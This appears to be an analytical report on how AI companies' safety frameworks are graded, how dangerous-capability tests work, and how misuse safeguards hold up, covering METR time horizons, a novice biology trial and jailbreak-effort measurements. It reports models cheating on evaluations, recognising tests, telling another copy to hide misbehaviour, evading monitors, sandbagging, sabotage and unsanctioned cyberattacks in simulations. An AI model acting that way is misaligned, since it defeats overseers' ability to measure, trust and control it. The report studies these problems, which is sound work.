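The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and from a survey answered by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in each domain from A+ to F, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute publishes only the average grades.

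For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

The institute criticised the updated frameworks of the leading American companies for having "weak teeth". Some still lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions. It urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and it could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. It found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. The reviewers also criticised the industry because four companies had weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

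These complaints closely match SaferAI's, even though the experts were grading newer documents. SaferAI's score of 34 per cent for Anthropic, for example, is for a version of its framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

### Would another grader give the same marks?

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both graded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their rankings match, except that SaferAI placed Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind. The institute's four indicators for frameworks have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions, so the two gradings are probably not independent, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

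AI Lab Watch and SaferAI both scored Google DeepMind at 20 per cent, but AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 per cent and SaferAI gave it 21. SaferAI explains that it looks only at explicit commitments, and that Meta's framework has more detail on threat scenarios and on monitoring after release. Broader scorecards also count things such as published safety research. This explanation is plausible, and it means the disagreement is partly about what to measure. But a reader who wants to know how seriously Meta takes safety will get an answer that depends heavily on the scorecard.

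SaferAI's study did not measure how often two graders working separately would agree, because its reviewers checked scores that a colleague had already given. An average criterion is worth about 1.5 per cent of the total (100 ÷ 65), so raising one mark from 25 to 50 adds about 0.4 points. Three such changes could reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. One such change would be enough on one of the heaviest criteria, coverage of the main known risks, which is worth 5 per cent. The order in the middle of the ranking therefore means little, but the top and bottom are fairly secure, because the 26-point gap between Anthropic and Cohere is far too large to come from a few changed marks.

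Some of the published marks are also hard to reconcile. On numerical capability thresholds, Amazon gave no number but received 25 per cent for referring to "material uplift", which researchers could in principle measure. xAI received 10 per cent, although it gave two numbers. It required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. SaferAI marked xAI down for not explaining why these tests indicate the risk. That objection is fair, but it seems to hold xAI to a stricter standard than Amazon.

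The study also claims that no company sets a measurable threshold for its safeguards, such as a refusal rate above 99 per cent. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 amounts to a refusal rate above 95 per cent. SaferAI had classed that limit as a test of the model's danger instead of its safeguards, and so gave xAI 0 for safeguards.

The written summaries contain plainer mistakes. The NVIDIA summary praises the company's "robust risk modeling methodology" and then lists a lack of risk modelling as a weakness. The Google DeepMind summary commends three councils that, according to the same study, the company had removed from its framework. This second error does not seem to have affected the marks, since Google DeepMind received only 10 per cent for having an advisory committee.

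SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, which it discloses. It helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that then came third. People who know what a grader is looking for can write a document that scores well, even if the grader is scrupulous. G42's third place therefore deserves more caution than the overall findings, on which the company has little effect. G42 alone has the best mark on three criteria, including the one for a management risk committee, but without it SaferAI's weights would still give a peer ceiling of about 52 per cent, instead of 54.

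### Does a better grade mean less risk?

Even consistent grades could measure the wrong thing, because SaferAI gives credit for describing a practice whether or not the practice is good. A company gains marks for promising an outside audit even if it picks an auditor without the expertise or independence to find anything. Amazon has the highest score for protecting model weights, 74 per cent, largely because it spends nearly three pages describing its security, down to the encryption standards. These details are useful, but they don't show that the security would stop a capable thief.

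Another problem is that SaferAI averages the four dimensions, so a good score in one makes up for a bad score in another, whereas a failure at one step of risk management can undo the rest. xAI scored 5 per cent for risk treatment, which means its framework makes almost no specific commitments about safeguards. Its total of 16 per cent is still close to the median because it scored better at identifying and analysing the risks those safeguards are supposed to reduce.

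The marks also don't reliably follow conduct. xAI shares the top mark, 75 per cent, for committing to tell the public about its risks, although it had released Grok 4 without the safety report that usually accompanies a new model. In the other set of grades, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each earned a D- for safety frameworks without having published one. The Future of Life Institute attributes those ratings largely to Chinese regulation. Both companies are one step below xAI, which does have a framework, so readers can't learn much about the documents from the lowest passing grades.

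The grading rubric by Alaga and colleagues, written in 2024 when only four companies had frameworks, comes closer to assessing whether a framework reduces risk. It has seven criteria and 21 indicators that make them more concrete. Credibility and robustness cover the framework's likely effect on risk and its allowance for uncertainty. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment cover how hard the commitments are to meet, how likely the company is to meet them, and whether the staff responsible have the power to do so. Transparency and external scrutiny cover outside checks.

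A framework can match every best practice in the industry and still fail on credibility. Alaga and colleagues suggest that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. SaferAI's peer ceiling cannot reveal such a shortcoming because it compares companies only with one another.

The disadvantage is that few people can answer such questions consistently. The paper proposing the rubric acknowledges that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, that graders may struggle to tell the six grades apart, and that the criteria carry equal weight although they are probably not equally important. It suggests three ways to apply the rubric: surveys of outside researchers, a process in which experts discuss their grades and then revise them, or audits with access to confidential information. The grades in the paper are invented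 examples.

SaferAI took nearly the opposite approach, using a detailed checklist that makes its marks easier to verify but measures the text instead of the danger. No published study appears to have linked a framework's score on any of these scales to lower risk.

### The companies' case for loose wording, and the case for grading

The frameworks themselves include some of the companies' reasons for their choices. OpenAI notes that many of its possible safeguards need more research. Cohere leaves out nuclear risks and models that replicate themselves because it considers studies of their likelihood too immature. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic says that rigid commitments can distort a company's judgement of its own models.

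SaferAI partly accepts this argument. It says flexible wording may be appropriate in frameworks that help a company learn how to manage risk, which it distinguishes from frameworks that let outsiders hold the company to account. It concludes that the current documents are better suited to learning, although the new laws increasingly rely on them for accountability. The companies' argument is strongest for loss of control, where the science is unsettled. It does not explain why a company can't appoint an internal auditor or promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

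The documents are worth grading despite these problems. When one company commits to a practice, the others find it harder to call that practice impractical. Anthropic, for instance, specified how often it would repeat its evaluations, both in elapsed time and in growth in computing power, while seven of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on that criterion. Regulators may soon have to judge whether a framework is adequate, and Alaga and colleagues argue that regulators should start building the skills now. Grades also give the public some defence against companies that exaggerate how good their frameworks are.

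The hope that grades will push companies to improve has less support. SaferAI cites four works for the claim that companies often respond to public evaluation. Two are about how a company's social record helps it attract staff, and one is about publicly shaming corporate offenders. The fourth, presumably cited by mistake, is a study of contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian adolescents. SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, and over the following year OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all revised their frameworks in ways that lowered their scores. There is no sign yet of the "race to the top" that Alaga and colleagues hoped for, though the companies might have weakened their frameworks further if nobody had been grading them.

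## Whether tests detect dangerous capabilities in time

A written commitment to add safeguards takes effect only when a test result triggers it. The tests must therefore detect any dangerous capability the model has, early enough for the company to add them before anyone can misuse the model.

### From a threat scenario to a decision

Suppose a company worries that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Its staff specify a scenario, including the attacker's skills, the weapon and the equipment. They set a threshold for how much help is too much and build a proxy test, such as an exam on laboratory problems. Then, in a step called elicitation, they try to draw out everything the model can do by removing its training to refuse and giving it useful tools. Finally, they score the results and decide whether the model needs safeguards.

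A mistake at any step can cause a false negative, where a dangerous model passes as safe, or a false positive, where the company restricts a model that could not have caused the harm.

| Step | How a dangerous model can pass | How a harmless model can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Attackers take a route nobody considered | The attack would fail for reasons unrelated to AI |
| Threshold | The bar is too high | The bar counts help that a search engine also gives |
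| Proxy test | The test leaves out a skill that matters | The model passes an exam, but novices cannot use its answers |
| Elicitation | Testers use weaker tools than an attacker would | Testers have skills that no attacker has |
| Scoring | Testers count a real ability as a failure | Testers count a trick as a real ability |
| Decision | Managers read an unclear result as safe | Managers read an unclear result as dangerous |

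A false negative puts a dangerous model into use without the protection it needs, and the company may be unable to undo the damage if someone has already copied the weights. A false positive costs money, delays releases, and hurts legitimate users, such as a virologist whose questions the model refuses to answer.

Seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in 2025 include a commitment on elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. Anthropic's framework required tests on models without safety training and with at least basic fine-tuning (extra training for the task). OpenAI's describes any one-time elicitation attempt as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. A test result that correctly rules out a dangerous capability at release can therefore be wrong months later, if users find better ways to work with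 the same model.

### The measurement critique

Kasirzadeh (2024) was an early critic of this process. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* treats the first version of Anthropic's policy as a measurement model, which links something people can't observe, here the risk of catastrophe, to things they can, such as test scores. Such a model must be valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results.

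She argued that Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe, devastation "directly caused" by one model, left out harm from several models used together and indirect harm, such as an arms race. She also said that Anthropic had not justified its figures for deaths and economic damage and had left its highest safety levels undefined. Red-teaming, she added, could not cover every possible input or match the skill of every attacker, and nothing held a developer responsible for a false negative.

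Some of this has changed. Anthropic has replaced its open-ended levels with four thresholds, each with its own measures. OpenAI's framework now covers some systems of AI agents that the company uses only internally. California can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks. Kasirzadeh had proposed going further by linking a company's financial obligations to how accurately it classifies risk. The justification for the figures has improved much less, since companies still attach no probabilities to them.

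Researchers have also begun to test the validity of exams directly, by checking whether a model that does well on one helps a novice in a laboratory.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group had the internet but no AI tools, while the other also had the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff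 who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a modified virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), so the models made no detectable difference.

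The smaller outcomes were more favourable to the language models. In the cell task, 69 per cent of the group with models succeeded, against 55 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the last four tasks, more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model afterwards and estimated that language models raise the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that the models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

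These results are a serious problem for thresholds based on written tests. Leading models were outperforming experts on written questions about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, but a company that took those scores as proof that the models substantially help novices would probably have been wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that the tests overstate the help novices get because experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

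The trial is much weaker as evidence that the models were safe. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so it had roughly a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also measured the average novice's performance, whereas the danger may come from a few unusually capable or persistent people. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

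Even a precise estimate would not have settled whether the models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic did not specify in its 2025 threshold whether a factor of 1.4 would count as significant help. The models also date from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

The trial also raises doubts about expert judgement, which companies use to interpret their tests, though this is evidence from a single trial. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of people would complete the core tasks without language models and 27 per cent with them, overestimating both the success rates and the benefit of the models. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the study and had a representative on its advisory board, but Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design.

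### When the score depends on the scorer

Reliability is easier to examine in software, where METR has tested many models in a similar way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may work much faster.

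In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest flagship model. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
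| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about 18 months of progress, so the scoring rule changes the estimate more here than a year's difference between models would.

None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure could hide a real ability. Counting it as success treats finding the answer the same as doing the research. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, because other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term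 trend suggested that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of existing models.

Cheating is a particular problem at the top of the scale, where models fail few tasks. METR needs some failures to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. Lee (2026) writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had an interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. METR later warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

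Errors in the human completion times add more uncertainty. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for them could lower the leading models' time horizons by about 30 per cent, with a plausible range of zero to 60 per cent.

When a model scores at or near the maximum on a test, the result can show that the model is above a low capability threshold but cannot rule out that it is also above a high one. A company needs to rule that out before it goes without stronger safeguards.

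In November 2026, METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. Its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has a longer full title, which adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one new task, models had to design evaluations for METR, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

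These results support Witkin's argument in *Against the METR graph* (January 2026) that METR's software tasks were too artificial to predict real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, now claims that internal data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research. METR (2026) had acknowledged part of the problem, reporting horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

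Whether a model seems close to automating AI research therefore depends heavily on whether it is tested on coding or judgement. This choice may already matter for Anthropic, whose threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the speed of AI progress. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted study from November in which METR claimed that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at the company.

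### Models that recognise a test

A model can also give a misleading result if it knows it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed "substantial situational awareness". OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a statement quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

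A model that recognises a test may still do its best instead of sandbagging. The cheating that METR found would make a model look more capable if testers missed it, whereas sandbagging is meant to make a model look less capable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks for long-term goals.

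Testers can check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. This check works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. METR praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

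METR warned that a future model that never appears to cheat may have become more honest, or may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders cannot tell which from an ordinary test before release, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems. The European Union's code of practice asks companies to minimise the risk of sandbagging and suggests fine-tuning as one technique, but a company cannot easily prove that it has succeeded.

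### How much a model can improve between tests

Even an accurate test goes out of date. If an ability doubles at a steady rate, its growth between two tests is:

growth = 2^(months between tests ÷ months per doubling)

The 2025 paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while Newsroom America gives a more recent figure of four months. At that rate, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 2.8 in six months (2^1.5 ≈ 2.8).

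| Time between tests | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |

Suppose a company decides that a 20-hour horizon is dangerous, tests its models every six months, and finds that its best model has a horizon of 8 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the company's best model would pass 20 hours after a little more than five months and reach about 23 hours by the next test. To avoid this, the company would have to act at 7 hours (20 ÷ 2.8, where 2.8 is the growth over six months). If it also needed two weeks to finish the test and two months to install the safeguards, it would have to act at about 4.6 hours.

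This example uses software abilities, and nobody has shown that models' ability to help with biological weapons grows at the same rate. Companies also test new models before release, so a long interval between tests matters most for models they use internally and for older models that improve with new tools.

The frameworks' testing intervals fall roughly within the table's range. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, or sooner if "effective compute" (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) had grown fourfold. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's illustration, a fourfold increase would take about seven and a half months, so the six-month rule would apply first. If progress were twice as fast, it would take less than four months.

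Microsoft promises an initial assessment at least every six months. Naver aims for one every three months, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold. Google DeepMind and Amazon link further tests to new models or significant changes instead of fixed dates.

The safety margins are less clear than the intervals. Anthropic's 2025 policy required abilities to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold but did not say how far. In the example, a six-month interval would need a margin of at least a factor of 2.8. Kasirzadeh had asked for a larger margin than Anthropic's first policy set, along with longer and more varied testing.

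Evaluators can also gain a margin by considering models slightly better than the one they are testing. When METR assessed GPT-5 in August 2025, it also judged that slightly better models were unlikely to be dangerous. That judgement had held up when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November and found a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. But METR's next full report on an OpenAI model came seven months later, according to the list in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though it published time horizons for three other OpenAI models in between.

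Outside testers also get little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release but got four, NPR reported. A voluntary standard for evaluators states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. If an ability doubles every four months, it grows by only about 20% during a month of testing. The greater danger of a four-day test is that testers have little time for elicitation and miss something the model can already do.

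### Acting when a company "cannot rule out" an ability

Companies have responded to much of this uncertainty by applying safeguards before they have proof that a model is dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did this in 2025, when they could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly says the company is "treating" three models as High capability for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. This approach is close to the precautionary principle that Kasirzadeh had recommended for the higher safety levels, under which a company has to show that its model is safe.

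If its first tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, G42 runs deeper tests before deciding whether the model has reached the threshold. The company also presumes that a model is safe if it scores lower than another developer's model that evaluators have definitively placed below the threshold. If the evaluators were wrong about the other model, G42 would repeat their mistake.

An invented example shows how much the burden of proof matters. Suppose a company tests 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous, and gets these results:

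| Test result | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly has the ability | 8 | 2 |
| Unclear | 10 | 38 |
| Clearly lacks the ability | 2 | 40 |

If the company acts only on clear evidence of danger, it misses 12 of the 20 dangerous models and restricts 2 harmless ones. If it instead acts whenever the tests fail to rule out the ability, it misses only 2 dangerous models but restricts 40 harmless ones. This second policy raises the probability of detection from 0.4 to 0.9. With the other probabilities from the earlier example of a framework's effect (0.9, 0.8 and 0.5), the total reduction in risk rises from about 14 to 32 per cent.

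Restricting the unclear models is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than about four times (38 ÷ 10) as bad as restricting a harmless one. If it is more than 20 times (40 ÷ 2) as bad, the company should also restrict the models that its tests cleared, so the test would have no effect on the decision.

The rule cannot correct the error when a dangerous model clearly passes a test, which may happen if the model hides an ability well or the testers leave out an important skill. The two dangerous models in the bottom row still go without safeguards.

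Treating a model as High as a precaution leaves the threshold untested. Once the safeguards are in place, the company no longer needs to find out whether the model was dangerous, so it never learns whether its test was a good predictor. A list of models treated as High shows how often OpenAI was cautious, but not how many could have helped a novice build a weapon. Laboratory trials could show this, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time companies had released newer models.

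Companies can follow a "cannot rule out" rule most easily when they already have affordable safeguards. OpenAI's framework tells the company to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so a false positive there would be far more disruptive. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached Critical for AI self-improvement, even though it had no robust measurement of the model's time horizon. That judgement was reasonable given the other evidence, but it was based on what METR thought most likely. Under a strict "cannot rule out" rule, METR would have had to show either that the highest estimate of the time horizon, over 270 hours, was wrong or that a model with that time horizon would still be safe.

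## Whether safeguards work once a threshold is crossed

Researchers can test many of a framework's safeguards by attacking them, so this step has more direct experimental evidence than most of the others.

### What the companies switched on

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its third safety level, ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one set of measures against misuse and another against theft of the model's weights.

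Anthropic's main safeguard against misuse is real-time classifiers, which at first covered only the biological part of the threshold. It exempts vetted customers from them if their work needs the blocked information. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks and hires firms to look for jailbreaks on black markets.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect its model weights against theft. One of them limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that copying them within this limit would take a long time, giving staff a chance to notice.

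OpenAI first applied its High safeguards for biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, and for cyberattacks in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. In September 2026, it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical for cyberattacks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists further measures, many of them concerning what the model might do on its own. Staff encrypt saved copies of the model and run it in stricter isolation. A monitor reviews everything the model does with tools, along with its written reasoning, and alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI also runs a version of this monitor when the model uses tools for customers.

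### What a block rate leaves out

The simplest measure of a misuse safeguard is the share of harmful requests it blocks. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic took 25 harmful biology questions and disguised them with known jailbreaks to make about 10,000 test prompts. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), its classifiers blocked 99.7 per cent of these prompts. They blocked only 64.6 and 72.3 per cent of the questions in two public test sets, but Anthropic had not expected them to block every question because those sets leave out the most dangerous ones.

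A high block rate can give false comfort because an attacker can try again. If a safeguard blocks a share *b* of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − bⁿ

If a safeguard blocks 99.7 per cent of attempts, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Bengio and colleagues report the same effect in prompt injection attacks, where attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time. The same calculation gives that success rate for a safeguard that blocks 93 per cent of single attempts.

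One successful request may not help much, however. Anthropic's experts expect a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. If each request had a 0.3 per cent chance of getting through, the novice would get almost none of them. The greater danger is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field, because anyone who finds one can reuse it for each request. Anthropic designed its safeguards mainly to make such methods rare, so the effort needed to find one is a more useful measure than the block rate.

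### How much effort an attack takes

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, compared two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on the first system, using a weakness that was already public. On the second, it took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

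An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers took longer to get past in a public challenge on chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the safeguards on the first of eight questions, only four got through all eight. Those four needed 50 hours on average, and none took less than an estimated 33.

Experts have also broken safeguards against cyberattacks within a day. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. According to Penligent, a security vendor summarising OpenAI's system card, UK AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours.

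| System | Misuse tested | Who attacked | Effort for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier leading system, unnamed | Biological | UK AISI expert | 10 minutes |
| Leading system released six months later, unnamed | Biological | UK AISI expert | Over 7 hours |
| Anthropic's earlier classifiers | Chemical | Public challenge | 50 hours on average, for the four who succeeded |
| GPT-5.5, before final updates | Cyber | UK AISI | 6 hours |

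These times are only roughly comparable. The attackers differed in skill, and the public challenge asked for detailed answers to fixed questions. Anthropic also warns that the classifiers it deployed may be easier to defeat, because they were smaller than those in the challenge and tuned to block fewer harmless requests.

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that generates them against the best-defended systems, which could make expert hours a less reliable guide to an attacker's costs. Even manual jailbreaking is affordable for a well-funded group. Anthropic's top reward of $26,000 comes to $520 an hour for a jailbreak that takes 50 hours. At that rate, seven hours of expert work would cost about $3,600. A lone novice would find jailbreaking much harder, and the biological thresholds are mostly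 about novices.

Anthropic's framework required models to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse but set no minimum number of hours that a safeguard had to withstand. Anthropic interpreted the requirement as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It argued that nobody could justify a precise target because the underlying risk was too uncertain. That is a fair point about the science, but without a target, a company can meet its own standard with a safeguard that an expert can defeat in a working day.

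### Whether a successful attack helps anyone

A jailbreak may get a model to answer but make the answer worse. In the public challenge, Anthropic graded answers by the number of useful details they contained. Jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 details per question, compared with 7.0 from a model without safeguards. The difference probably overstates how much jailbreaking worsens answers, because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. On one question, the jailbroken answers were slightly better than those from the model without safeguards. UK AISI reports that its universal jailbreaks gave results close to those of a similar model with no safeguards.

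Anthropic also ran a trial with 24 people who had scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology. They spent up to 16 hours writing a plan to acquire a dangerous virus. Eight people had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The people with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two groups, while those using the jailbreak did no better than those with only the internet.

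This trial is the closest published test of whether a safeguard removes the help a novice would have received, and the result is encouraging. But groups of eight are too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warns that other jailbreaks may degrade the answers less. The trial also measured written plans, and a better plan may not lead to success in the laboratory, where Hong and colleagues detected no benefit from language models on the core tasks.

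How quickly a developer blocks a new jailbreak also matters, because an attacker who needs weeks of help may lose access partway through. Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of older attacks and tested it on newer ones. The attackers' success rate fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Building the new classifier took under an hour and evaluating it took another one or two, though deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected an effective public jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Its report contains no later count to check this forecast against.

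### Refusing harmless requests

The repair raised the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocked on GPQA-bio, a set of difficult biology questions, from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Ordinary users rarely ask such questions, so these figures are weak evidence about typical traffic, but they suggest that biologists could run into the safeguard fairly often. Anthropic says that it greatly reduced wrongful blocking between its research and the released product, but it doesn't give a rate in either ASL-3 report.

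When dangerous requests are rare, a classifier that wrongly blocks even a small share of harmless requests affects many people. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches every dangerous request but wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. It would block about 100 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Exempting vetted customers reduces the number of wrongly blocked requests, but it also lets someone who steals an exempt customer's access key avoid the classifier.

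OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones than its predecessors. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers and other safeguards used in the released product, so the results don't show how often customers are wrongly refused. Showing that a safeguard has become stronger requires measuring both how often it blocks harmful requests and how often it blocks harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would block every attack.

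### Theft, and models acting on their own

Outsiders know much less about security against theft. Anthropic hires specialists to simulate attacks on its systems, but does not say in its account of ASL-3 how many attempts succeeded or how far the attackers got. It has good reason to withhold these details, which would help a real thief. Readers have only evidence of effort, such as the 5.2 per cent of employees who worked on security, and Anthropic's admission that it still had to reduce the exceptions to its own controls.

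ASL-3 was also not meant to stop theft of model weights by employees who can gain access to systems that process them, or by state programmes that specifically target Anthropic.

Measures against a model acting on its own need another kind of test. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and invited METR to review it. The model had not reached the relevant threshold, so the framework did not yet depend on the report. OpenAI had more reason to act in 2026, after its agents left a test environment. It simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and its monitor flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as it flagged GPT-5.6 Sol.

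Other tests were less favourable. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. UK AISI found that, in simulations, Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra made such attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent.

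OpenAI's and UK AISI's results can both be correct, because a model has fewer opportunities to misbehave in ordinary coding than in a simulated cyberattack. The simulated attack is probably more informative about the risk of a rare disaster. But the simulation did not include all of the model's protections, so it cannot show how often the safeguards would have stopped the attack.

### Did frameworks cause the improvement?

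UK AISI found little evidence that models become harder to attack simply by becoming more capable, an explanation that would leave no role for frameworks. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences and which systems they choose to protect. A framework could be one reason for that effort.

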